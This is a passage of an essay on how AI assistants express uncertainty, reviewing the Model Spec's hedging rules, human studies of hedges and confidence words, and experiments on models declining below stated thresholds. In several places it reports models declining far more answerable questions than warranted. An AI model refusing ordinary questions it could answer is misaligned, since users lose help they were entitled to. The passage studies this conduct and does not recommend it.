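Suppose an unhedged answer would make a user 99% certain, and a hedge would lower this to 85%, the assistant's actual certainty. The hedge changes what the user does only if the certainty they need lies between those two figures. Someone filling in a quiz will write down 1932 if they are more than 50% certain, so the hedge makes no difference. Someone who wants 95% certainty before combining two medicines would take them after the unhedged answer but call a pharmacist after the hedged one. OpenAI's rule separates the two cases by using the user's threshold instead of a fixed one, though the assistant still has to guess what that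 threshold is.

A developer could test whether a hedge would influence users by showing some an unhedged answer and others a hedged one, then comparing what they do. Whether the hedge should influence them is a value judgment. OpenAI's "should" rightly requires a warning even for users who would take the tablets whatever the assistant wrote. But deciding how careful users ought to be requires weighing the harm of a bad combination against the harm of a missed dose, and OpenAI doesn't do this.

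OpenAI's rule also covers doubts that would influence a user but shouldn't, because it joins "would" and "should" with "or". For example, a 1-in-10,000 doubt might frighten an anxious patient into skipping a dose they need. The model can presumably leave out a doubt that small, since it is also told to consider the degree of uncertainty, but OpenAI doesn't say how small a doubt must be to leave out.

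In its essay, OpenAI proposes a good test of whether a rule is clear. One reader should be able to write an answer that another recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule, except in borderline cases. The uncertainty rules mostly pass this test in the medicines example, since nearly everyone would agree that an assistant that is only 85% sure shouldn't give a flat "Yes, they're safe together". They fail it in the bridge example, where one reader could accept "It opened in 1932" because an error would hardly matter, while another could insist on "I think" because there is a fair chance, 15%, that the answer is wrong. The accuracy rule doesn't settle the disagreement, since "sufficient confidence" is as undefined as "reasonable certainty".

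### How well models follow the rules

OpenAI has published a measure of how often its models comply with the Model Spec as a whole. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six models on 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, graded each reply using the Spec and a note on what compliance meant in that case. It scored each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passed if the median score was 6 or 7.

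| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The model that graded the replies also scored highest, and it may have favoured replies like its own, though Guo and Wolfe checked the grading notes against human judgments of sample replies. They also warn against relying too heavily on the absolute scores, because the prompts are mostly simple and the scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up.

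The overall percentages are weak evidence about uncertainty in particular. The 596 prompts cover 225 points, an average of fewer than three prompts per point, so even a separate score for the uncertainty rules would depend on a small number of conversations.

Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer about 3% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA and GPT-5-mini about 63%, although the company meant its Model Spec to apply to both. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the document, so o4-mini may not have followed it. But the Model Spec states no threshold, so nobody can say whether 63% was too high, too low or about right.

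Grading replies one at a time also can't show whether a hedge was justified, because the grader sees the same words however confident the model is. "I think it opened in 1932" is a good reply from a model that is 85% sure, but by the standard of the "hello" example it is slightly faulty from a model that is practically certain. To distinguish the two cases, a developer would have to measure the model's confidence separately, or ask it thousands of questions with known answers and count how often the answers it introduces with "I think" are right.

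## What listeners take from an expert's or a chatbot's confidence

Even a fully justified "I think it opened in 1932" is useful only if the user understands how much doubt the assistant means. Every rule that lets a speaker hedge depends on this. Comment e relies on jurors learning how strong an expert's opinion is, and OpenAI expects a hedge to influence what a user does. Surveys and experiments suggest that listeners notice expressions of doubt but often misjudge how much doubt the speaker has. Even listeners who judge it correctly don't always make better decisions.

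### What doctors and lawyers mean by "reasonable medical certainty"

Mark Dias, a neurosurgeon at Penn State, and his colleagues surveyed 294 medical specialists, including child abuse paediatricians, forensic pathologists and eye doctors, about the phrase "reasonable medical certainty". Almost all (95%) had testified in court, but only 37% were comfortable with their own definition of the phrase. According to *Better definition needed for reasonable medical certainty in child abuse cases* (Abbasi, 2016), about half defined it as a probability of 90% or more, almost a third as 50% or more, and 2% as less than 50%.

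Two opposing experts could use the same words when one is 98% sure and the other 50%. Lawyers seldom ask for the percentage, so jurors would probably think the two were equally certain. Dias and his colleagues recommend that experts state their threshold for certainty when they testify.

Some of the definitions contradicted themselves. Ten doctors required abuse to be at least 70% likely but also said it didn't have to be the most likely diagnosis. If abuse is at least 70% likely, the other explanations share at most 30%, so none of them can be more likely.

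Of the doctors, 27% interpreted the phrase differently in criminal and family courts, and 9% interpreted it differently for murder and assault charges. Dias thinks this is wrong because experts should use the same standard whatever the charge. A good reason to agree is that jurors already demand more proof in a criminal trial, so a doctor who also demands more counts the stakes a second time. An assistant would make the same mistake if it were 85% sure that two medicines were safe together but wrote "possibly safe" because an error would be serious. The user, who also knows that an error would be serious, would then discount an estimate that was already too low.

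Lawyers and judges disagree about the phrase at least as much as doctors do. Johnston-Walsh and colleagues, a team that included Dias, surveyed 91 legal professionals in Pennsylvania, most of them judges. They asked how likely abuse should be before a doctor testifies to it with reasonable medical certainty, and 66 people answered:

| Lowest acceptable probability | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Above 5% or 25% | 3% |
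| Above 50% | 15% |
| Above 75%, 80% or 85% | 47% |
| Above 90% or higher | 35% |

Pennsylvania's courts have held, at least in malpractice cases, that an expert who is only slightly more than 50% sure does not meet the standard. About 18% of these professionals would have accepted such an expert. Training hadn't helped, because only eight people reported any. Two of them had learned that the phrase could mean as little as 5%, and one had learned that it meant more than 99%.

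In the same survey, 29% of respondents said that abuse could be the second or third most likely explanation. The second most likely explanation can't have a probability above 50%, yet 97% had set a threshold of 50% or higher. About a quarter of respondents therefore seem to have contradicted themselves.

Respondents agreed with one another more when the evidence was clear. When a hypothetical doctor testified that a toddler with several fractures at different stages of healing had been abused, 83% agreed. Only 7% agreed when a neighbour had seen the child fall. The sample was small and came from email lists for judges and district attorneys, so we can probably learn little from it about defence lawyers.

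Johnston-Walsh and colleagues argue that the confusion could lead to two kinds of wrong verdict. A doctor who means 50% might help convict an innocent parent if jurors hear 95%, and one who won't use the phrase below 99% might help return a child to an abuser. Both errors are plausible, but the cases the paper describes are weak evidence for them. In the two it discusses at length, accused men went free and were later convicted of other crimes against children, but neither outcome seems to have depended on what the phrase meant.

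*Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty* argues that courts should either drop the phrase medical experts use to state their certainty or define it uniformly. Courts that have defined it have put the threshold anywhere from just over 50% to nearly 100%. A definition in one state wouldn't be enough, because medical experts testify all over the country.

### What jurors and readers hear

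The forensic commission feared that jurors would take "reasonable certainty" to mean something close to proof. In two experiments on fingerprint evidence published in 2013, Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell found that people judged a suspect's guilt much the same whether the examiner described a match in simple words or claimed near certainty. They gave the evidence less weight when the examiner admitted that a mistake was possible. If the same is true of other evidence, forbidding a phrase will do less for jurors than requiring experts to discuss how they could be wrong.

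Even outside court, people give widely varying numbers for the same probability word, as *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) recounts from more than fifty years of research. Their answers vary more for negative terms such as "unlikely" than for positive ones. But people agree well enough about five terms, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", that professions can build standard scales from them.

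In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and his colleagues tested the IPCC's scale on the public in 24 countries. Participants read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the intended probabilities. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the official definitions, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, the estimates moved towards the official meaning. This supports putting a number next to the word, as IPCC authors may do but OpenAI's models by default do not.

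Small changes in a chatbot's wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different introductions:

| Introduction | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

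All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. With so few, the order of "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the gap between 4% and 68% is not. "I'm not sure" was also the most common expression of doubt that the researchers collected from chat models. If an assistant is 85% sure of 1932 but writes "I'm not sure, maybe it's 1932", the user will probably ignore a good answer.

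### When a hedge sends people to check

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest experiments on what people do after a chatbot hedges. They gave 404 American crowd workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some workers could only search the web for answers, while the rest could also see replies from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. One group saw replies with no hedges. In two other groups, half of the replies began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal terms ("There is uncertainty, but...").

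Workers who saw first-person hedges gave the same answer as the AI 75% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw none. They were more accurate, at 73% compared with 64%. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but neither change was statistically significant. One possible reason for the difference is that workers were more likely to blame first-person doubt on the system and impersonal doubt on the difficulty of the question.

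The researchers also looked separately at the questions that the AI had answered correctly and incorrectly. These are the workers' own scores, with the hedged and unhedged figures from the first-person group:

| What the worker saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unhedged answer | 92% | 44% |
| Hedged answer | 89% | 52% |
| No AI answer | 78% | 65% |

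Hedging reduced reliance on wrong answers by about eight points and on right answers by about three. Impersonal hedges showed a smaller difference, reducing reliance on wrong answers by 15 points and on right answers by 12. These comparisons were exploratory, so the exact figures are less reliable than the main results.

The hedges helped even though the researchers had placed them at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. They probably helped by making workers look elsewhere, which tends to show whether an answer is right. In the first-person group, workers reported using their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

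Hedging still helped only a little. Nearly half the workers accepted a wrong answer that came with a hedge, and workers who had never seen the AI did better on the same questions.

### Knowing that an answer is doubtful

People who can't check an answer gain much less from a warning. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a chatbot's answers were to be right. The answers came from older OpenAI and Google models, and each participant judged 40.

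Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey.

The researchers then had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in replies of three lengths. Participants' confidence rose and fell with these words, as it should. It also rose with the length of the reply, although longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that hedges and then writes three paragraphs supporting its answer may undo the effect of the hedge.

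To test the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. Participants' estimates were considerably more accurate for these responses, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions were no more accurate than before. Most lacked the specialised knowledge the questions required. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

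This helps to explain why Kim's workers benefited from hedges and these participants didn't. Learning that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only if the person can get a better answer from a web page, a pharmacist or their own knowledge. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with confidence scores that had a similar result. Users followed the AI more when its score was high, but their decisions were no better, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them.

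Explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that adding an explanation increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when the reply gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Explaining the AI's uncertainty may not help either. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that such an explanation made no difference to how confident people were in their decisions. The AI's level of certainty did affect their confidence, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

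### Percentages and highlighted words

A percentage is more precise than "I'm not sure", but it may have less effect on what people do. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web. A quarter of the participants saw no measure of uncertainty, and the rest saw one of three displays:

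| Display | Agreed with the AI | Own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 67% | 65% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 73% | 65% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The single score made people slightly less confident in their own answers, but it didn't change how often they agreed with the AI. Shading individual words increased agreement, whereas a warning should reduce it.

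Participants who saw scores for each step of the reasoning clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no scores, and also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the detailed display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. Relying on the scores this way is safe only if they are accurate, and models often give high scores to wrong answers.

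These results are a warning for anyone who, like Yona and colleagues, wants assistants to hedge specific details. Their proposal could still work, because a sentence such as "I'm not certain of the engineer's name" is much easier to act on than red shading. But readers can also take detailed information about doubt as a sign that someone has already done the checking.

The experiment doesn't settle whether words or percentages are better, because it didn't show some people "very likely" and others "85%" for the same answer. The scores were also the model's own, so they may have been too inaccurate to help. In another experiment that Poelitz and colleagues describe, an AI's stated confidence affected users' beliefs, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they followed the AI. A user who has seen an assistant get ten dates right may pay little attention to the percentage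 beside the eleventh.

### Hedges in the wrong places

Poelitz and colleagues studied what happens when hedges are aimed well or badly. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece to an AI, which has to find it among 24 similar pieces. The person can't see what the AI has picked. In the study, 210 people read these exchanges and decided whether to accept each move or intervene. Each person saw one version of the AI's messages:

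| The AI's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped considerably, even without mentioning confidence, because people could compare it with the piece they had asked for. An assistant can give users a similar check by naming its source or the bridge it thinks they mean.

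Hedges on wrong moves reduced acceptance of those moves by a further 21 points and reduced acceptance of right moves by only five. But the researchers could place these hedges only because they already knew which moves were wrong. When they placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty instead, acceptance fell by 18 points for right moves and seven for wrong ones. They conclude that hedges placed this way can do more harm than good.

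On these particular moves, the confidence of the model, GPT-4.1, predicted whether it was right no better than chance, so its hedges were about as random as those in Kim's experiment. Kim's workers could search the web when they saw a hedge, but people judging the puzzle had nothing to consult, so they mostly just accepted fewer moves.

### Do people stop noticing?

Hedging every answer is useless even to an attentive user. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the hedged answers had a 40% chance of being wrong and the asserted ones only 10%, so the user knew which to check. If the assistant had hedged all 100, the user would have had to treat each answer as 22% likely to be wrong.

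People would probably also stop noticing "I think" if an assistant used it in every reply. Computer users pay less and less attention to security warnings that they see repeatedly, according to research cited in *Safety Nudges* (2026). *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes the same risk for AI disclaimers, which often appear on every answer whatever its topic or reliability, so that users come to treat them as background text. But extending this to "I think" is an inference from other kinds of warning, and *Safety Nudges* calls for longer trials to find out whether users keep noticing useful AI warnings once the novelty has gone.

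There is more direct evidence that frequent hedging puts users off. After eight questions, the workers in Kim's study rated how willing they would be to use the system. Those who had seen first-person hedges on half of the answers gave it 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for those who had seen none. One complained that the system was "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges didn't lower the rating, but they also prevented fewer errors.

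A lower rating may be fine for a system that is wrong half the time, but it is a problem for developers because users can choose a more confident competitor. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that people prefer more certain responses, so training models on those preferences rewards sounding sure. It also cites a study in which moderate uncertainty increased trust, so a few well-chosen hedges needn't drive users away.

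### What the experiments leave out

Most of these participants were crowd workers paid to answer other people's questions for about twenty minutes, not patients deciding whether to take their own tablets. A frightened patient might check an answer more carefully than a crowd worker would, or might be more willing to believe a reassuring one. The experiments were also too short to show what people do after months with the same assistant.

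The AI was wrong half the time in the two medical experiments and more often in the puzzle study, an unrealistically high error rate for many everyday questions. Current assistants are right far more often about things like famous bridges, so hedging those answers is more likely to make someone reject a right answer and less likely to save them from a wrong one. Most of the replies also came from models at least a year or two old. Newer models may be better at hedging the answers that are likely to be wrong, which could change the results more than any improvement in wording.

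Records of real conversations would avoid some of these problems but create others. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that the records show what users type next but little about what they believe or later decide. For example, if a user reads "probably safe" and closes the window, the record doesn't show whether they called a pharmacist.

### Words, numbers or silence

Kim's results allow a rough comparison of the three options for an assistant that is 85% sure. If users behaved as the workers did, about 85% of them would end up with the right answer after a flat assertion, 84% after a hedge and 76% after no answer. For the bridge, where all errors are about equally harmless, "1932" is as good as "I'm not sure, but it seems to be 1932", and declining to answer is clearly worst. If the assistant hedges, it should use something like "I'm fairly sure".

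For the medicines, the number of users who believe a wrong reassurance matters more than overall accuracy. Of every 100 users wrongly told that a medicine is safe, about 56 would believe a flat assertion and 48 a hedged one, while 35 would have reached the same wrong conclusion on their own. Hedging would therefore prevent only about 15% of the errors users would make after a flat assertion.

The earlier scores for the medicines assumed that a warning would prevent about 84% of the harm. If the true figure is 15%, a hedged wrong answer loses about 16 points instead of 3, and the assistant would need to be about 96% sure before a hedge was better than declining. At 85%, it would do better to decline than to say "I think they're safe together." "Check with a pharmacist before combining them" may work much better than that hedge, because it directs the user to a better answer instead of only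 casting doubt on this one. Kim's hedges didn't include this kind of advice, so the experiment can't show how many people would follow it.

An assistant should express its confidence in both words and numbers. Budescu's readers understood "very likely" better when a numerical range appeared beside it. In Villavicencio's work, a score alone had little effect on what participants did. An assistant could write, "Check with a pharmacist first. I think these medicines are safe together, but there's about a 15% chance that I'm wrong." It should keep any explanation short and give a source that the user can open.

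Declining to answer, unlike hedging, leaves users aware that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. A weak guess from an assistant can therefore replace a user's justified doubt. But declining worked fairly well in Kim's experiment because 93% of the workers without an AI answer searched the web, and a user asking about two medicines may not look any further.

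## Whether language models can apply a threshold

"I don't know" is useful to users only if the assistant says it about the right questions. A developer could tell a model to answer only when it is more than 80% sure, but the model would have to judge its own chance of being right and act on that judgment. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that a model's confidence does affect whether it declines to answer, but many models respond weakly or not at all to the number in the instruction.

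Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, divides the task into three requirements:

- Declining has to be an available reply. A model that treats every question as a demand for an answer will never decline, whatever the threshold.
- The model has to compare the threshold with a probability of being right. A model that declines because the prompt sounds strict isn't doing this.
- The model needs a usable estimate of that probability, and has to use it. A badly calibrated model can follow a threshold exactly and still give many wrong answers.

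Researchers have mostly tested the choice between answering and declining. An assistant that may also hedge must apply two thresholds, which is presumably harder.

### Four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which have all since been surpassed by newer models. Each model answered SimpleQA questions that came with a note stating how much credit it would earn for declining, which set the threshold at zero, 50%, 75% or 90%. The models declined more often as the threshold rose.

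The four models still answered too often. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, they all scored worse than a model that declined every question, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at the 75% threshold were right. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, misapplied the threshold or both, and the scores can't show which.

A 50% threshold was easier. This table gives the average score per question when an error costs one point:

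| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Stated, with a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

In the consistency check, the error-reducing method mentioned earlier, the model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. The check also raised all four scores at the higher thresholds.

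GPT-5-mini declined 63% of these questions when given no scoring rule. When Kalai and colleagues told it never to decline, it declined only 1.5%. Its share of right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when free to decline. GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, so it could identify, to a useful degree, the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

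### Does confidence drive the decision?

A model might decline for reasons unrelated to its confidence, such as the topic of the question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on several older models. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as four-option multiple choice, and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option for declining.

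GPT-4o chose the fifth option, declining to answer, 57% of the time. Its earlier confidence affected this choice about ten times as much as the question's difficulty or subject did. At 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or decline, although the prompt included only an instruction to be careful, with no number.

To test whether confidence was the cause, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They took the difference between its average activity on 25 questions where it was confident and on 25 where it wasn't, and used this as a confidence signal. The model declined 28.2% of new questions without intervention, 7.0% when they added the signal, and 66.5% when they subtracted it. This is strong evidence that something like confidence drives the decision to answer or decline.

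But Gemma's confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were right. Its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of just 0.62. With the signal added, Gemma answered 93% of the questions and got 53.7% of those right. With the signal subtracted, it answered only 33.5% and got 59.2% of those right. Gemma was using its confidence to decide whether to answer, which meets the third requirement, but withholding many more answers made the remaining ones only slightly more reliable.

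Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to decline below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but followed it only loosely. At a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer even when it was 80% confident. According to Moon, GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 10%. It should have answered every question at that threshold, because picking one of the four options at random would be right 25% of the time.

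The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. With the prompt that worked on GPT-4o, Gemma declined less than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline most at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions when it was free to choose. Their results therefore describe models and prompts that they had selected partly for how often the model declined.

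### Rewarding "I don't know"

A developer who can't alter a model's internal activity can still change the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that combines a request for the model's confidence, the points for each outcome, and five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 0.4. Whenever the model declined, the researchers asked for its best guess to see whether it was declining the questions it would have got wrong.

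They used PopQA, a set of factual questions with many obscure subjects, and three fairly small or old models:

| Model | Answered, ordinary prompt | Share wrong | Answered, *I-CALM* prompt | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 53% | 56% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 44% | 71% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 68% | 45% | 52% |

The models mostly declined questions they would have got wrong. GPT-5 mini, for example, declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. With a simpler prompt to say "I don't know" when uncertain, Llama declined 99.8% of the questions.

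Under the announced payoffs, an answer with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. This is more than the 0.4 earned by declining only when p is above 70%, so 70% is the threshold for answering. The prompt made the three models more careful, but each was still right on less than 70% of the questions it answered and would have earned more by declining every question.

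Even extreme payoffs changed GPT-5 mini's behavior much less than they should have. Using a version of the prompt without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. A model that followed the payoffs would answer only when it was more than 99% sure, but the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42%. They also tried a reward of 40 points for declining, which was more than any answer could earn. This made the model more cautious, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

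An error penalty and a reward for declining to answer can set the same threshold, so a model that calculated the threshold would respond to both in the same way. But GPT-5 mini responded much more to the reward. Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance with either wording in a small check, so the difference may not hold for stronger models, and a developer would have to test both.

### "I abstain"

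Moon shows most clearly how a model can seem to obey a threshold without doing so. The main experiment covers four small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, each in three versions from successive stages of its later training. The models answered short factual questions under the rule that Kalai's team had used, which states a threshold and gives matching credit for declining. In some tests the prompt also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

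At a threshold of 75%, that line raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% *lowered* the rate by 0.8 points. Without the line, the same change lowered it by 5.5 points. The table gives the share of questions that the final version of each model declined, along with three larger models that Moon also tried:

| Model | No line, 50% threshold | No line, 90% | With line, 50% | With line, 90% |
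|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |

The extra line affected the first requirement by making "I abstain" an obvious reply. It did not make the models compare a probability with the threshold. Even with no threshold in the prompt, the line raised the average rate of declining to answer from 4% to 54%.

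A high rate of declining is therefore not evidence that a model obeys a threshold. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the assistant was 90% sure of 60 answers and 60% sure of the other 40. If it obeys the threshold, it declines those 40 questions at 80% and none at 50%. Another assistant might decline the same 40 at every threshold because the prompt mentions declining. Testing only at 80% would not distinguish the two. Measuring only the rate would also not reveal an assistant that declined 40 questions at random. Moon recommends reporting how often a model declines, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

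#### Were the models just unsure of everything?

A model that declines 93% of questions at a threshold of 50% could be applying the threshold correctly, if it assigns nearly all its answers a less than 50% chance of being right. This is plausible for such small models. OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at that threshold, and when it had to answer those questions, it got only 32% right.

But the models had better information about whether their answers were correct than they used. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the replies into realistic probabilities, and checked which answers passed the 50% threshold. On average, 46% of the answers passed, and 71% of those were correct. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% of the questions.

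A rate of 93% has little room to rise, but four other open models that Moon tried declined only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line in place. Their rates still rose by at most 3.4 points between thresholds of 50% and 90%.

Without the line, no single level of confidence could explain some of the decisions. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 90%, unless its confidence has changed. On average, the 12 versions broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions, and one version did so on 40%. The experiment can't rule out that the stated threshold itself changed the models' confidence.

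#### Giving the model the probability

Moon also tested whether models could apply a threshold when they didn't have to estimate their own chance of being right. Moon showed each model its own answer, a probability that the answer was correct, and a threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or decline. A model told that its answer was 70% likely to be right should give it at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires.

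The models did somewhat better, at 0.18, when the prompt contained only the numbers and no question. Some models' responses seem to have depended on both the stated probability and the model's own confidence in the answer. The two had about equal weight for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, so a low score doesn't prove that these models can't compare two numbers.

Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, so these larger models could apply a threshold to a probability they were given. But on ordinary questions, changing the threshold barely changed how often they declined to answer. An assistant could therefore pass a test of threshold arithmetic and still not use it when a user asks about two medicines.

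Rewording the rule had more effect than changing the threshold. At the 75% threshold, two paraphrases without the "I abstain" line produced rates of 35% and 10%. A line that gave permission to decline but set no threshold produced a rate of 55%.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Earlier attempts to train models to decline questions often made them too cautious. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of this research by Wen, Yao and colleagues, describes models that were trained on examples of "I don't know" and began to decline questions they could have answered. The survey also found conflicting evidence on whether the habit of declining carries over to new subjects.

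Training a model on some thresholds may not teach it to apply others. Moon trained OLMo 3 on about 2,300 trivia questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%, using examples that gave an answer only when its estimated probability of being correct was above the threshold. The trained model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. It had apparently learned only how to respond to the two prompts used in training.

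The results were more orderly when the model was trained on four thresholds instead of two. It answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. This was a single training run that also used more examples, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement. The new behaviour was also fragile. Users often ask an assistant for short answers, and when the prompt also contained the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered 93% of the questions at the 75% threshold.

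In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several replies and training makes the better ones more likely. They used thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% in training and tested the model at 65% and 85%. Training made the model much more cautious, but raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions it answered by only two percentage points. The share fell just as much for a version trained with the same error penalty throughout.

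The training method may explain part of this. A right answer scores 1 minus the threshold, a wrong answer loses the threshold, and declining to answer scores 0. At a threshold of 60%, a right answer therefore scores 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6, and at 90% they score 0.1 and −0.9. The training compares eight replies to the same question. If all eight attempt an answer, a right one beats a wrong one by exactly 1 point at either threshold, so the model can learn about the threshold only when some of the replies decline to answer.

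Training may still work despite these failures. Moon applied the two-threshold training to another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. At a 75% threshold, which was not used in its training, the model scored better than it would have by always declining. Moon also cites earlier research in which models each trained for a single penalty did well when the penalty was high. A company could train one model for medical questions this way, but it would then need to send each question to the right model.

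### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also take the decision away from the model. The model always produces an answer, a second step estimates the probability that the answer is right, and an ordinary program shows the answer only if that probability is above the threshold. The program applies the threshold exactly, and raising it can never cause more answers to appear. This meets Moon's first two requirements, so how well the method works depends on how accurate the estimate is.

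Developers usually estimate the chance that a model's answer is right by asking the model whether the answer is true and taking the probability it assigns to "true". This figure is often far too high. To correct it, they collect questions with known answers and check how often the model is right at each probability level. If answers rated at 95% are right 60% of the time, the program treats 95% as 60%.

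Terven and colleagues compared this approach with several others. They also trained a separate "selector", a copy of the model that learned from 8,000 of the original model's answers to tell right ones from wrong ones. Where a method needed training or correction, the data came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The researchers then tried every method unchanged on another set, NQ-Open. The figures average the results at thresholds of 65% and 85%:

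| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Share wrong | NQ-Open: answered | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, varied thresholds | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Outside threshold, uncorrected estimate | 71.0% | 35.7% | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| Outside threshold, corrected estimate | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Outside threshold, trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

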